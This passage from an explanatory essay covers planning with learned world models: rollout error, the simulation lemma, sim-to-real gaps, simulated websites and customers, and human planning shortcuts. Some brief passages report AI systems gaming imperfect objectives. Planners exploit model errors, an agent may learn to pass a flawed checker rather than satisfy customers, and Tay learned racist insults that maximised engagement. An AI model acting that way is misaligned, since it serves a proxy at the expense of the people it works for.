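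The diamonds are weaker evidence of long-range planning than the 24,000 actions suggest. When Dreamer 4 plays, it follows the policy it learned in imagination and doesn't search. People also supplied the outline of the plan, through a fixed series of prompts that led it from one intermediate item to the next. The robot in *V-JEPA 2* likewise relied on subgoals it was given to pick up and move objects.

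### How errors grow over a rollout

A simple example shows why long rollouts are difficult. Suppose the real state is a single number that follows the rule x(t+1) = a × x(t), and the model's prediction is too high by 0.01 at every step. The old error is multiplied by a at each step, and the model adds another 0.01. After n steps the total is

error = 0.01 × (1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹)

| Steps | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.05 |
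|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.09 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 26.1 |

The model is equally accurate in all three columns, but the world's dynamics shrink earlier errors when a = 0.9 and magnify them when a = 1.05.

Better models help little in the second case. With a = 1.05, a model ten times as accurate takes about 95 steps instead of 50 to reach an error of 2.1. With a = 0.9, even a model ten times less accurate than the original never has an error above 1. The dynamics of a task therefore matter as much as the accuracy of the model. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a general bound of the same form, where a is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby states.

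In *SmallWorlds*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) measured how errors grow in learned world models. They trained four types of model on random recordings of simple simulated physics, games and robot tasks. Each model received ten real steps and then predicted the next 90 from the actions alone.

MoSim, a model that learns how fast the state is changing, was extremely accurate at first, but its error then grew exponentially. The other three models had flatter error curves. A model that always predicted the same average state could also have a flat curve, so flatness isn't necessarily a good sign. Li and colleagues suggest that the three models gradually lose information about the starting state and fall back on general patterns of motion.

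Over all 90 steps, MoSim still had the lowest error for a rotating object, about 0.0000001 compared with 0.0012 for the next best. In the video game Pong, where the state can change abruptly, it was the worst of the four. On a task with a spinning object, the shrinking case from the table, the error fell over time, probably because the object came to rest. All the models received exact positions and speeds, so the test leaves out the difficulty of working from camera images.

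### The simulation lemma

A planner is mainly interested in how good a plan is, so what matters is how far errors in predicted states distort predicted value. The standard answer is the *simulation lemma*, which the *Lipschitz Continuity* paper credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states it as

|J(π, M) − J(π, M̂)| ≤ 2γ × ε × R_max / (1 − γ)²

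J(π, M) is the total discounted reward that policy π earns in the real environment M, and J(π, M̂) is what it earns in the model M̂. R_max is the largest possible magnitude of a one-step reward. The model's error, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same one-step outcome in M̂ and in M, across all states and actions.

The quantity 1 / (1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of steps that count. It appears squared because a longer horizon gives errors more time to build up and also more rewards to distort. Suppose R_max is 1 and ε is 0.01:

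| γ | Effective horizon | Limit on the error in value | Largest possible difference between two values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 198 | 200 |

This is a useful guarantee for ten steps but guarantees almost nothing for 100, even though the model is never wrong by more than one percentage point.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derived a tighter bound, which grows less than proportionally with model error. They also showed that no tighter bound is possible, because some environments reach it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further progress has to come from changing what models are trained to predict, not from better proofs. But the bound describes the worst case, and a planner can do far better than the lemma guarantees in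 a task that shrinks errors, like the one with a = 0.9.

One proposal is to skip the rollout altogether. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares two ways to choose among candidate plans whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. A system that simulates H steps and then evaluates the result can misjudge a plan by up to

ε_eval + min(1, H × ε_sim)

where ε_sim is the simulation error per step and ε_eval is the error of the final evaluation. A system that predicts the reward directly has a single error, ε_w. In either case, the chosen plan falls short of the best by at most twice the error. If the best plan leads by more than that, the system is certain to pick it.

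With 50 steps, a simulation error of 0.01 and an evaluation error of 0.05, the first formula gives 0.55, so a direct predictor with an error of 0.2 has the better guarantee. But the formulas don't show how hard such a predictor is to train, and a long and varied task may need far more examples. The predictor, like MuZero's model, also has to be retrained when the goal changes.

### Plans that exploit the model's errors

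The lemma assumes that the model is nearly right everywhere. Real models are usually accurate only for situations like those in their training recordings, and a planner can easily consider plans that lead to other situations. Suppose no recording shows a robot's arm hitting a cup, and the model wrongly predicts that the arm will pass through it. If the shortest route to the goal goes through the cup, that plan gets the best score. This tendency to choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong about them is called *model exploitation*. As with overrated actions, a more thorough search makes it worse.

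One defence is to keep rollouts short. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) starts each rollout from a real recorded state and follows the model for only a few steps, typically fewer than ten according to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The system trains its policy on these short rollouts. It needed less real experience than earlier model-based methods and eventually did as well as the best model-free ones. But because the model predicts only those few steps, a value function has to estimate the rewards after them, and it has errors of its own. The system also can't explore situations far from any recorded state. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) relaxes the limit by adapting rollouts to an estimate of where the model is reliable.

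Another defence is an *uncertainty penalty*. A developer trains several models on the same recordings and lowers the score of any plan on which their predictions disagree:

adjusted score = predicted reward − λ × disagreement

A large λ makes the planner also reject good plans that are unfamiliar, while a small λ gives little protection against model errors. Training several models takes more compute, and they may all make the same mistake, in which case the penalty is zero even though their predictions are wrong. Dreamer 4 has a related safeguard, which penalizes policies that stray far from the human players' behavior. This keeps the policy in situations covered by the model's training data, but makes it harder to discover a strategy that no player used.

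Developers can also train the model on its own predictions, as in MuZero's five-step training, where the model itself produces each hidden state after the first. The model then learns to handle the kind of inputs it will receive during planning. But training is slower because each step has to wait for the one before, and errors that only appear after the fifth step go uncorrected. Dreamer 4 uses a substitute that needs less computation. Its model trains on frames with varying amounts of noise, and during rollouts the program adds a little noise to earlier frames so that small flaws in them have less effect on the next prediction. Too much noise would hide details needed for that prediction.

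The choice of training recordings can also create errors that a planner exploits. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's policy partly on clips in which players succeeded, but they didn't train its world model on those clips. A world model trained mostly on successes might have predicted success whatever the player did.

### Language models as world models

Language models can also predict what an action will do, in text instead of images. Ni, Liu and colleagues tested them in situations where the result depends on other people's decisions (*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, October 2026). Their main test was Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write secret orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at the same time. A game engine computes the real result exactly.

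When OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol received every player's orders, it predicted the whole next board correctly in 40.5% of cases. When it received only one player's orders, that fell to 7.5%. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model trained on 20,000 examples from recorded games, fell from 65.1% to 20.8%. Most of the difficulty therefore came from predicting the other players' orders. GPT-6-Sol predicted only 21% of these individual orders correctly, slightly worse than always guessing each unit's most common order.

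Qwen3-8B's predictions were much less accurate when each one was based on the last. After five steps, it scored 55 out of 100 on a measure of how many pieces it had placed correctly, compared with 87 when it received the real board before each step. When it also received everyone's orders, it scored 94 using its own predictions and 98 using the real board.

Ni and colleagues then tested whether plans made inside a language model would work in the real game. DipNet, an existing program that had learned to imitate human players, chose the agent's orders, so the language model served only as the world model. The agent succeeded if it held at least as many supply centres (the territories that players compete for) after ten phases as at the start. The researchers then replayed the same orders in the game engine, where the opponents responded to the real board.

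| World model | Other players' orders | Success inside the model | Success when replayed in the engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Sol | Hidden | 83.6% | 39.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Hidden | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | Given | 41.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Given | 55.6% | 50.6% |

When DipNet made its plans in the engine, it succeeded in 65.0% of games. When the other players' orders were hidden from the language models, the models made DipNet's plans look about twice as successful as they were. This overestimate almost disappeared when the models received those orders, so their poor guesses about opponents caused most of it. The plans still did worse than those made in the engine, which suggests that errors about the rules also made them somewhat worse.

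The replayed success rates probably understate how useful the models could be. The agent had to follow its original orders for all ten phases, even after the real board diverged from the imagined one. A system that replanned after each phase would have avoided some of those failures. The opponents were also copies of one fixed program, so the figures may differ against people.

The study also found direct evidence of model exploitation. The agent considered up to 32 sets of orders at each turn, and the language model predicted the outcome of each one. With more candidates, the predicted gain of the chosen set kept rising, but its real gain didn't. More candidates did help the same search when the model received all the players' orders, because its predictions were then accurate enough.

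Even the flawed models were useful for training. A new policy trained on 1,000 real games succeeded in 47.5% of tests. Adding 1,000 imagined games raised this to 53.5%, and adding 1,000 more real games instead raised it to 54.0%. Prediction errors may matter less in training because the policy learns only general habits from the imagined games, and no single move depends on one prediction being right.

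### Losing track of the state

A language model can make mistakes even when it has no opponents to predict. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (June 2026), Song and Cai gave agents puzzles with exact rules and no randomness. Each agent had to keep a written record of the current state and update it after each action. The researchers varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on, and compared its record with the true state at every step.

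In a puzzle about moving objects between rooms and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time with a state size of 5, sometimes failed with 10, and always failed with 20 or more. The error rate per item probably rises with the number of items, because a constant rate would produce a much smaller fall. If every item carried the same small, independent risk, a success rate of 97% with 5 items would only fall to about 89% with 20. Larger puzzles may also need longer plans, which could contribute to the fall.

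Song and Cai examined failed runs near the point of collapse, from two models on three kinds of puzzle. In 71% to 78% of these runs, the agent's record of the puzzle became seriously inaccurate before its first illegal action, typically two steps earlier. The illegal action came first in at most 3%. The agent may therefore have been choosing actions that made sense given its inaccurate record.

The collapse is steep partly because Song and Cai ran a pilot study and chose as their main puzzle the only one on which both models' success fell by at least 20 percentage points between neighbouring difficulty levels. Their figures don't clearly support their claim that stronger models collapse later, since the estimated breaking point was a state size of 18.9 for GPT-4o-mini and 15.6 for the larger GPT-4o. All the models tested were small or old, and the limits don't apply to the best current ones.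 Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved formal puzzles with plans of hundreds of steps, which requires tracking a large state.

Song and Cai showed that the agent's record usually failed first, but they didn't test whether correcting the record would have saved the run. Their results therefore don't necessarily conflict with those of Göbel and colleagues, who found that exact states from a simulator barely helped the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

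## Simulated environments and what they leave out

Training on the imagined Diplomacy games improved a new policy even though the model that produced them often mispredicted real play. A simulation can therefore be useful for practice even when its errors would ruin a plan. However, a system can only practise with what the simulation includes.

AlphaZero practised in a perfect simulator, because the simulator was the game itself. The rules provided exact positions and a score, and self-play provided an opponent that was always about as strong as AlphaZero. Chelsea Finn, who was then working on robot arms at Berkeley, pointed out in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that all such successes came from settings where "you can perfectly simulate the world".

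A simulator of the courier firm would lose each of these advantages. Its physics would be approximate, so a simulated van might stop sooner on a wet road than a real one would. A flood could happen only if somebody had included floods in the simulator.

The designer would also have to invent the reward, by deciding how much a late parcel matters compared with a wasted litre of fuel. A badly chosen reward can have strange results. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, was designed to engage people. According to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, it learned that racist insults did this best. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

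Finally, the simulator would need customers, drivers and rivals. AlphaZero can learn chess by playing against a copy of itself, but a copy of the firm's planning program would not behave like a customer.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's Cube

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how well a system performs in simulation and in the world. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) measured it with a five-fingered robot hand trained only in simulation. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to turn them without dropping the cube.

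The simulated cube had 26 rigid pieces, and the team had to bevel their edges because perfectly square pieces made the faces too hard to turn. The simulator could only approximate friction, the give in the plastic and the pull of the hand's tendons. To compensate, the team used *domain randomisation*, training the policy in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties and appearances. A policy that works in all of them can't depend on the exact value of any one property.

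In the automatic version of this method, the range for each property starts as a single value. The program regularly sets one property to the edge of its range and tests the policy there. It then moves that edge outwards if the policy does well and inwards if it does badly. By the end of training, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is about 9.8) and the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres.

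The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt to the particular cube it was holding. In simulated tests, its first flip of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which took about 4 seconds. Wiping its memory partway through slowed it down again.

Akkaya and colleagues compared training methods on an easier task, turning a plain block to a series of target positions. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 targets.

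| Training | Average targets reached in simulation | Average on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies differed only in the simulated worlds they trained in. The one with ranges chosen by people did slightly better in simulation but far worse on the real hand, so the simulated score did not predict the failure. Each real-hand average comes from only ten trials, but the difference is large.

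Randomisation mattered even more for vision. A vision system trained on unvaried images misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With varied images, the errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees in reality.

Solving a fully scrambled Rubik's Cube required 43 steps in a row, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The best policy was trained for months, in a project that used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience.

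| How the system sensed the faces | Completed half the steps | Completed all 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors inside the cube | 60% | 20% |
| Cameras only | 20% | 0% |

If every step were equally risky, a 20% chance of completing all 43 steps would mean about a 96% chance of success on each. The hand was therefore fairly reliable at single movements, but the correct plan still usually failed. These figures are from 2019, so they are weak evidence of what robot hands can do now.

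Randomisation works best for properties that somebody knows to vary. Akkaya and colleagues also used random neural networks to imitate physical effects they hadn't modelled. These networks may imitate an unexplained tug on a robot's finger, but they wouldn't produce events such as a flooded road or a cancelled order.

### Generated worlds

A learned world model can replace a hand-written simulator, which is slow to build. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 creates an environment from a text prompt and lets a person or an AI agent move around in it. According to TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren't ready for real-world applications*, Genie 3 produces 24 images a second, each based on the earlier images and the user's latest action. DeepMind has used it to generate practice environments for an agent called SIMA.

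Genie 3 keeps a scene consistent for only a few minutes, because it has to keep track of everything that has happened, including what is out of view. It also makes physical mistakes, such as people who appear to walk backwards. Unlike a chess program, which has an exact record of the board, Genie 3 has no separate record of its world to check an image against, so it builds later images on the mistake. An agent that practises there may learn to rely on physics that doesn't hold in the real world.

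TechTalks suggests, for now, using a generative model to lay out the scene, a conventional physics program to compute the movements, and a game engine to keep track of the objects. The drawback is that people have to write and connect the parts, and large learned systems have overtaken such hand-built combinations before.

On 29 January 2026, DeepMind opened Project Genie, a public prototype based on Genie 3, to some subscribers in the United States, according to PYMNTS's *Google World Model AI Accelerates Waymo Robotaxi Expansion*. A version for self-driving cars followed within days.

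### Waymo's simulated miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has far more real-world experience than OpenAI had with its robot hand. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and "billions" in simulation. Timothy B. Lee writes in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* (Understanding AI) that the company's 2021 figures were 20 million and 20 billion, or a thousand simulated miles for every real one. "Billions" is too vague to show whether that ratio has changed.

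Engineers can alter a recorded drive in simulation. If the car gave way to another vehicle, they can simulate what would have happened had it kept going. Simulators that only reconstruct a recording break down when the car moves too far from its original route, because the cameras never recorded the road from there. The Waymo World Model, adapted from Genie 3, generates the missing views, as both camera images and readings from *lidar*, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Engineers can also change the weather, the road layout or the behaviour of other road users.

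Waymo can also check the simulator against recorded drives. If it replays a real junction and the other cars behave differently from those in the recording, Waymo can see the error. The new model can also generate events that the fleet has never recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road, but Waymo has no recordings to check these against. A simulated elephant may look convincing but move unlike a real one. Waymo presents these scenes as preparation for rare dangers, but its announcement includes no measurements of how accurate they are or how much practice with them improves the driving.

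### Practice websites for language-model agents

An agent that learns to use the web by trial and error could send real emails or buy real plane tickets, so developers build copies of websites where mistakes do no harm. In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe how they did this for a family of web-browsing models from Microsoft.

People first recorded themselves using a type of site, such as email or a calendar. An AI coding agent used the recordings to write a working copy with its own interface, server and database. People then tested the copy and reported faults, such as buttons that did nothing, and the agent fixed them, usually over three to five rounds. The team filled the email site with the invented inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, including meetings and projects that were consistent with each other.

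A language model then explores the site and proposes tasks. The agent attempts each one using tools to click, type, scroll, save a fact for later and ask the user a question. After each attempt, a program compares the database with a copy made beforehand. If the task was to move Thursday's meeting to Friday, only that meeting should have changed. A language model judges whether the difference matches the task, and the program resets the database for the next attempt. When the task is to answer a question, the checker compares the agent's reply with a stored answer.

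This kind of checker works only if the right outcome is specified in advance. Awadallah and colleagues prefer to use a copied site whenever a task allows it, because the database check makes fewer mistakes than the AI judge they use for live sites. That is sensible for each task but skews the collection toward tasks with easily checked outcomes. A database can show that a meeting was moved, but not whether it was worth holding. An attempt to give the courier firm's owner the better year she or he wants would take a year to score.

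Tests also tend to leave out features of real websites. *WebChoreArena* (2025) uses simulated sites because product lists and review counts on live sites keep changing, so stored answers soon become wrong. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) tested agents on tasks from WebArena, a widely used set of simulated sites, but excluded those involving private logins, file uploads or information visible only in images.

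The copies also omit much of what makes real sites awkward to use. *WebForge* (2026) adds pop-ups, cookie notices and network delays, which it notes are missing from "sterile" environments like WebArena. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that mock sites have a narrow range of designs, while saved copies of real pages stop an agent from exploring freely. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) describes a coding agent that rebuilds sites from screenshots. A screenshot doesn't show what happens after a click, so the agent has to fill in much of the site's behaviour.

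Agents seem to learn more from better simulated sites. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* reports that agents trained on verified sites succeeded more often than agents trained on unchecked ones, by 6.2 percentage points on the WebArena tasks and by 14.2 and 16.5 points on two other tests. But all three tests were also simulated, and the full method changed the rewards as well as the sites.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a test with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The largest Microsoft model completed 72.3% of the tasks. However, 60% of its training data came from live websites and only about 13% from the copies, so the score doesn't show how much the copies contributed. On a set of less common tasks, the model took the right intermediate steps 73% of the time but reached a correct final result only 40% of the time.

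A test on live websites can still be easy. Agents did far worse on Xue and colleagues' test than on WebVoyager, an earlier test that also used live sites.

### Simulated customers

Many agents have to deal with people, so developers now simulate people too. In τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, one language model plays a customer who wants to return an order or change a flight. The agent can look up and alter records but has to follow the company's rules. It passes if the final database matches the expected one exactly and its replies contain the required information. Simulated users are now also used in training, according to *UserProxyBench* (2026), so their habits can shape what an agent learns.

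In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customers with 451 people and kept everything else the same. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often when most general-purpose language models played the customer, with rates of up to 77.8%.

Simulated customers tended to be polite and to supply all their details at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% for people. An agent that practises with such customers rarely has to find out what somebody wants. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues tried to make one simulator more realistic by rewriting its instructions to reflect their findings. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

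Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found errors in both directions. They chose 18 shopping tasks, evenly spread over six levels of difficulty according to how often GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated customer. By design, its average with simulated customers was therefore 50%. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, which looks close, but the individual levels were much further apart:

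| Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest level | 0% | 30.8% |
| Fourth level | 60% | 39.0% |

Chance may explain part of the first gap. Each task's level was based on five attempts, and a system with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail all five about a third of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the second gap. The average score across all the shopping tasks was about 68%, so repeating the fourth-level tasks with simulated customers would probably have raised their score, if anything.

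The same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which language model played the customer. With real customers, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated customers represented the second group less accurately.

The automatic checker is another source of error. Zhou and colleagues' participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it failed to be successful, and a third of those it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The participants weren't always right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the company's rules forbid. They were also acting out assigned roles, and people with their own money at stake might behave differently. Still, an agent trained to pass this checker would be learning a rather different goal from satisfying customers.

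### Three arguments about simulated practice

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that a shortage of good environments could hold back AI in the coming decades. The programs that mastered chess and Go were useful only for those games, although people had once expected that mastering them would require general intelligence. Neural networks learn what their training rewards, so broad abilities may develop only in environments with particular features that nobody has identified. Human evolution is weak evidence that such environments are common, because any species able to ask the question must have evolved in one. Critics replied that a lack of simulators had not held back work on Go, and that GPT-3 had learned a wide range of concepts just by predicting text.

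Later results favour the critics on general ability. GPT-6 Astra did well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions. That is hard to reconcile with narrow learning, unless the model's training included many similar games. But Ngo's concern applies better to the training of agents. Awadallah and colleagues conclude that more attempts in the same environments can't make up for a lack of variety. The shortage of varied environments is probably worst for work whose results nobody can check quickly, which includes much of the open-ended planning that AI systems do badly.

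A different objection, from Lee, is that a simulation can't supply facts nobody has observed. A government planning an invasion can't deduce the other side's morale or secret weapons from first principles, and it can't hold practice invasions to find out. Even a rocket simulator has to leave things out, and its designers can safely choose what to omit only if they already know how rockets fail. If they knew that sloshing fuel could throw a rocket off course, they could fix the rocket without simulating it.

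The elephant in Waymo's simulator is a weak counterexample because Genie 3 learned from a very large collection of videos. Somebody had filmed elephants, even if Waymo's cars never met one. The robot hand is a better counterexample. OpenAI didn't know the exact friction of the real cube, but it trained the hand on a wide range of values and let it adapt to the one it encountered. Simulation can therefore make up for a missing fact if the range includes the truth and the system can discover it during the task without ruinous mistakes, but the invasion meets neither condition.

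Lee also doubts that practice in an imperfect simulation can take a system far beyond human ability. His own example only partly supports this, since he reports that Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average human driver but struggle with directions from police officers. He argues that Waymo would have to simulate a human mind to simulate an officer properly.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has discussed how much computation it would take to repeat evolution in a simulation. He argued that most of the complexity that matters comes from other agents rather than from physics. The simulation could replace the exact way materials break, for example, with an arbitrary but complicated rule, at least until the simulated creatures began to build technology that depended on how materials really break. The other creatures would require no extra computation, because the simulation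 has to run them anyway.

AlphaZero supports part of this, since the rules of Go are short and nearly all the difficulty of its practice came from its opponent. Libratus, a program that learned poker by playing against itself, beat four professionals in 2017 even though it couldn't see their cards. But both programs could get good practice from any strong opponent. A customer-service agent has to deal with people as they are, and the simulated customers in τ-bench were often too helpful. Christiano's argument concerns how intelligence could develop, so these failures don't refute it, but they do limit its use for a planner with a particular job. The courier firm's program might become a shrewd negotiator by bargaining with copies of itself, but it wouldn't learn which customers in Corley pay late.

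## How people simplify planning problems

The courier firm's owner has no simulator to practise in, and she can imagine only a few plans before she has to act. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite brain recordings in which slow, step-by-step simulation took about 0.8 seconds per imagined state. At that speed, a minute of thought covers 75 states, whereas AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second. Other recordings show sequences with only 0.04 to 0.2 seconds between steps, though nobody knows whether these serve the same purpose. Even at 0.04 seconds per step, a minute would cover only 1,500 states. People therefore have to skip nearly all of the search, and experiments have identified several ways they do so.

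### Good enough options and familiar patterns

The satisficing planners described earlier take their name from an idea that Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, introduced in the 1950s. Someone who *satisfices* sets a standard, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that meets it. If one used van in five would suit the courier firm, the owner will look at about five, whether the market offers fifty or fifty thousand. She will probably miss the best van, and she still has to decide how high to set the standard.

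Simon also helped explain why chess masters find good moves so quickly. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), William Chase and Simon showed a master, a good club player and a beginner a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. The master placed the most pieces correctly when the position came from a real game, but had no advantage when the pieces were arranged at random. Chase and Simon concluded that the master remembered familiar groups of pieces, or *chunks*, while the beginner remembered individual pieces.

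Three players is a small sample, but the idea has lasted. According to *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players*, later versions of the theory hold that players remember typical groups of three or four pieces with the moves that usually go with them. Recognising a group then brings a move to mind before any search begins, much as AlphaZero's policy suggests moves.

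### Giving up on a plan after a large loss

People also cut their searches short. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers played a game with six boxes and two buttons. From any given box, each button always led to the same other box, and the move gained or lost the player money. After learning the moves, the volunteers planned sequences of two to eight moves to earn as much as possible.

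Certain moves lost 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group, but could lead to a gain of 140 pence. In the 140-pence-loss group, there was always an equally good route that avoided the loss, so people could save effort by ignoring everything beyond it without earning less. In the other two groups, doing so could cost them money.

Huys and colleagues compared several models of how people valued a move. A model that looked all the way to the end predicted 77% of their choices. The best model predicted 91%. It allowed for an attraction to boxes that had paid well in the past, and it assumed that people sometimes stop thinking partway:

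value of a move = its gain or loss + (1 − p) × value of the best continuation

Here p is the probability of stopping after that move, and the model allowed a different p for large losses. Suppose one route loses 70 pence and then gains 140, while another gains 20 pence twice. The first is worth 70 pence and the second 40. But someone who stops at the large loss half the time values the first route at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0 and picks the second.

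For 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated p was higher after a large loss than after other moves. Cutting the search short in this way is known as *pruning*. The estimate after a large loss was no lower in the groups where pruning cost money, which suggests that people prune by reflex rather than by calculation. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but this doesn't fully explain the result, because the data still supported pruning after Huys and colleagues allowed for this weighting.

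In short sequences, people often accepted a 70-pence loss to reach the gain that followed, but they tended to avoid the same loss when it came late in a longer sequence. This kind of pruning can discard the best plan, whereas alpha-beta search drops only provably worse lines.

### Splitting a task into parts

*Interplay of Approximate Planning Strategies* (Huys et al., 2015) reported that people playing a similar game also divided it into smaller tasks. This can greatly reduce the number of sequences to consider. With two choices at each step, a ten-step route has 1,024 possible sequences. Splitting it into two five-step routes leaves 32 for each half, or 64 in all. The traveller will find a good route this way only if the chosen halfway point lies on one.

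In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) studied how people choose an intermediate point when planning a route. Each of their 806 participants learned one of 30 networks of eight places by making journeys through it. During a journey, the screen showed only the connections from the current place. The places appeared in random positions around a circle, so distance on the screen didn't help participants find the route. Afterwards, participants said which place they would visit on the way from one place to another.

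The theory under test scores a subgoal by the length of the resulting plan and the time needed to find it:

score = −(steps in the plan) − (planning time)

The best subgoals therefore depend on how a person searches. A subgoal halfway to the goal helps a systematic search but slows a random walk, which might have reached the goal without passing through that point. Among the theories that derive subgoals from their purpose, the best predictor was a version of this one in which people search one step deep, then two, then three, until they reach the goal.

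A simple measure, how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places, predicted people's answers even better. A busy railway junction would score highly. But computing this measure exactly means finding the shortest routes between all pairs of places, which is far more work than planning one journey. Picking the places one has visited most would take less computation, but that predicted people's answers less well. How people find good subgoals with so little computation is still an open question.

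These answers are also only loosely linked to how participants actually planned. When several routes were equally short, the one a participant took passed through the subgoal they later named 75.4% of the time, compared with 70.5% for a route chosen at random from the same set. The instructions suggested setting subgoals, so the study is better evidence about which subgoals people pick than about how often they use them.

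A traveller can save effort by grouping places into regions. As *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* explains, the traveller first plans a route from region to region, then works out the details of only the current region. This takes less memory, and the traveller can set out before settling the whole route.

### Leaving obstacles out of the mental picture

Another way to make a problem easier is to think about fewer of the things in it. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, proposed that people keep only the details that improve their plan enough to justify the effort:

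value of a mental picture = how well its plan works in reality − number of details it includes

In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven movable obstacles in each. After every maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They generally reported more awareness of the obstacles that the formula included. In a later experiment, the obstacles disappeared before participants began to move, so they had to plan the whole route in advance. They then saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was the real one. The formula predicted both their accuracy and confidence.

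The formula describes the best simplification but not how anyone could find it. Seven obstacles allow 2^7 = 128 different pictures of the maze. To score one, a person would have to make a plan with it and then test that plan in the full maze. Scoring all 128 would take more work than planning with all seven obstacles.

*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that avoids this problem. In it, a person starts with an almost empty mental picture and imagines moving towards the goal. After each imagined step, they look at the area just ahead and add any obstacle in the way. They gradually forget obstacles that haven't mattered for a while. The person never has to compare different pictures, and on average the model includes fewer obstacles than the formula does.

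The two accounts differ when two routes look equally good but an obstacle blocks one of them further on. The formula always includes that obstacle. In the just-in-time model, a person notices it only if they happen to imagine that route first. Chen and colleagues reanalysed the data of Ho and colleagues to see which account fitted better. The table shows the correlation between each account's predictions and people's behaviour, where 1 would be a perfect match:

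| What people did | Best picture chosen in advance | Just-in-time picture |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered where an obstacle had been | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Uncovered hidden obstacles with the mouse, first experiment | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Uncovered hidden obstacles with the mouse, second experiment | 0.74 | 0.95 |

The memory test barely distinguishes between the two accounts. The difference is much larger in the mouse experiments, but their design favours the just-in-time account, since nobody can choose the best simplification of a maze before seeing what is in it. The stronger argument for the just-in-time model is that a person could carry it out. But it relies on obstacles that matter only at close range and stay in view throughout. When a courier firm plans a route, for example, a contract with a penalty clause may be in a drawer, and nothing along the imagined route would remind the planner of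 it.

People's mental pictures of a maze also include obstacles that neither the route nor the formula requires. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more aware of an obstacle if they were also aware of those closest to it, even after allowing for its usefulness under the formula. Attention seems to work like a spotlight that also lights up whatever is next to its target. People came closer to the ideal picture when the relevant obstacles were all on the left or all on the right of the maze. The size of the effect varied a lot between people, and a few showed hardly any.

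### Looking a few steps ahead, then relying on habit

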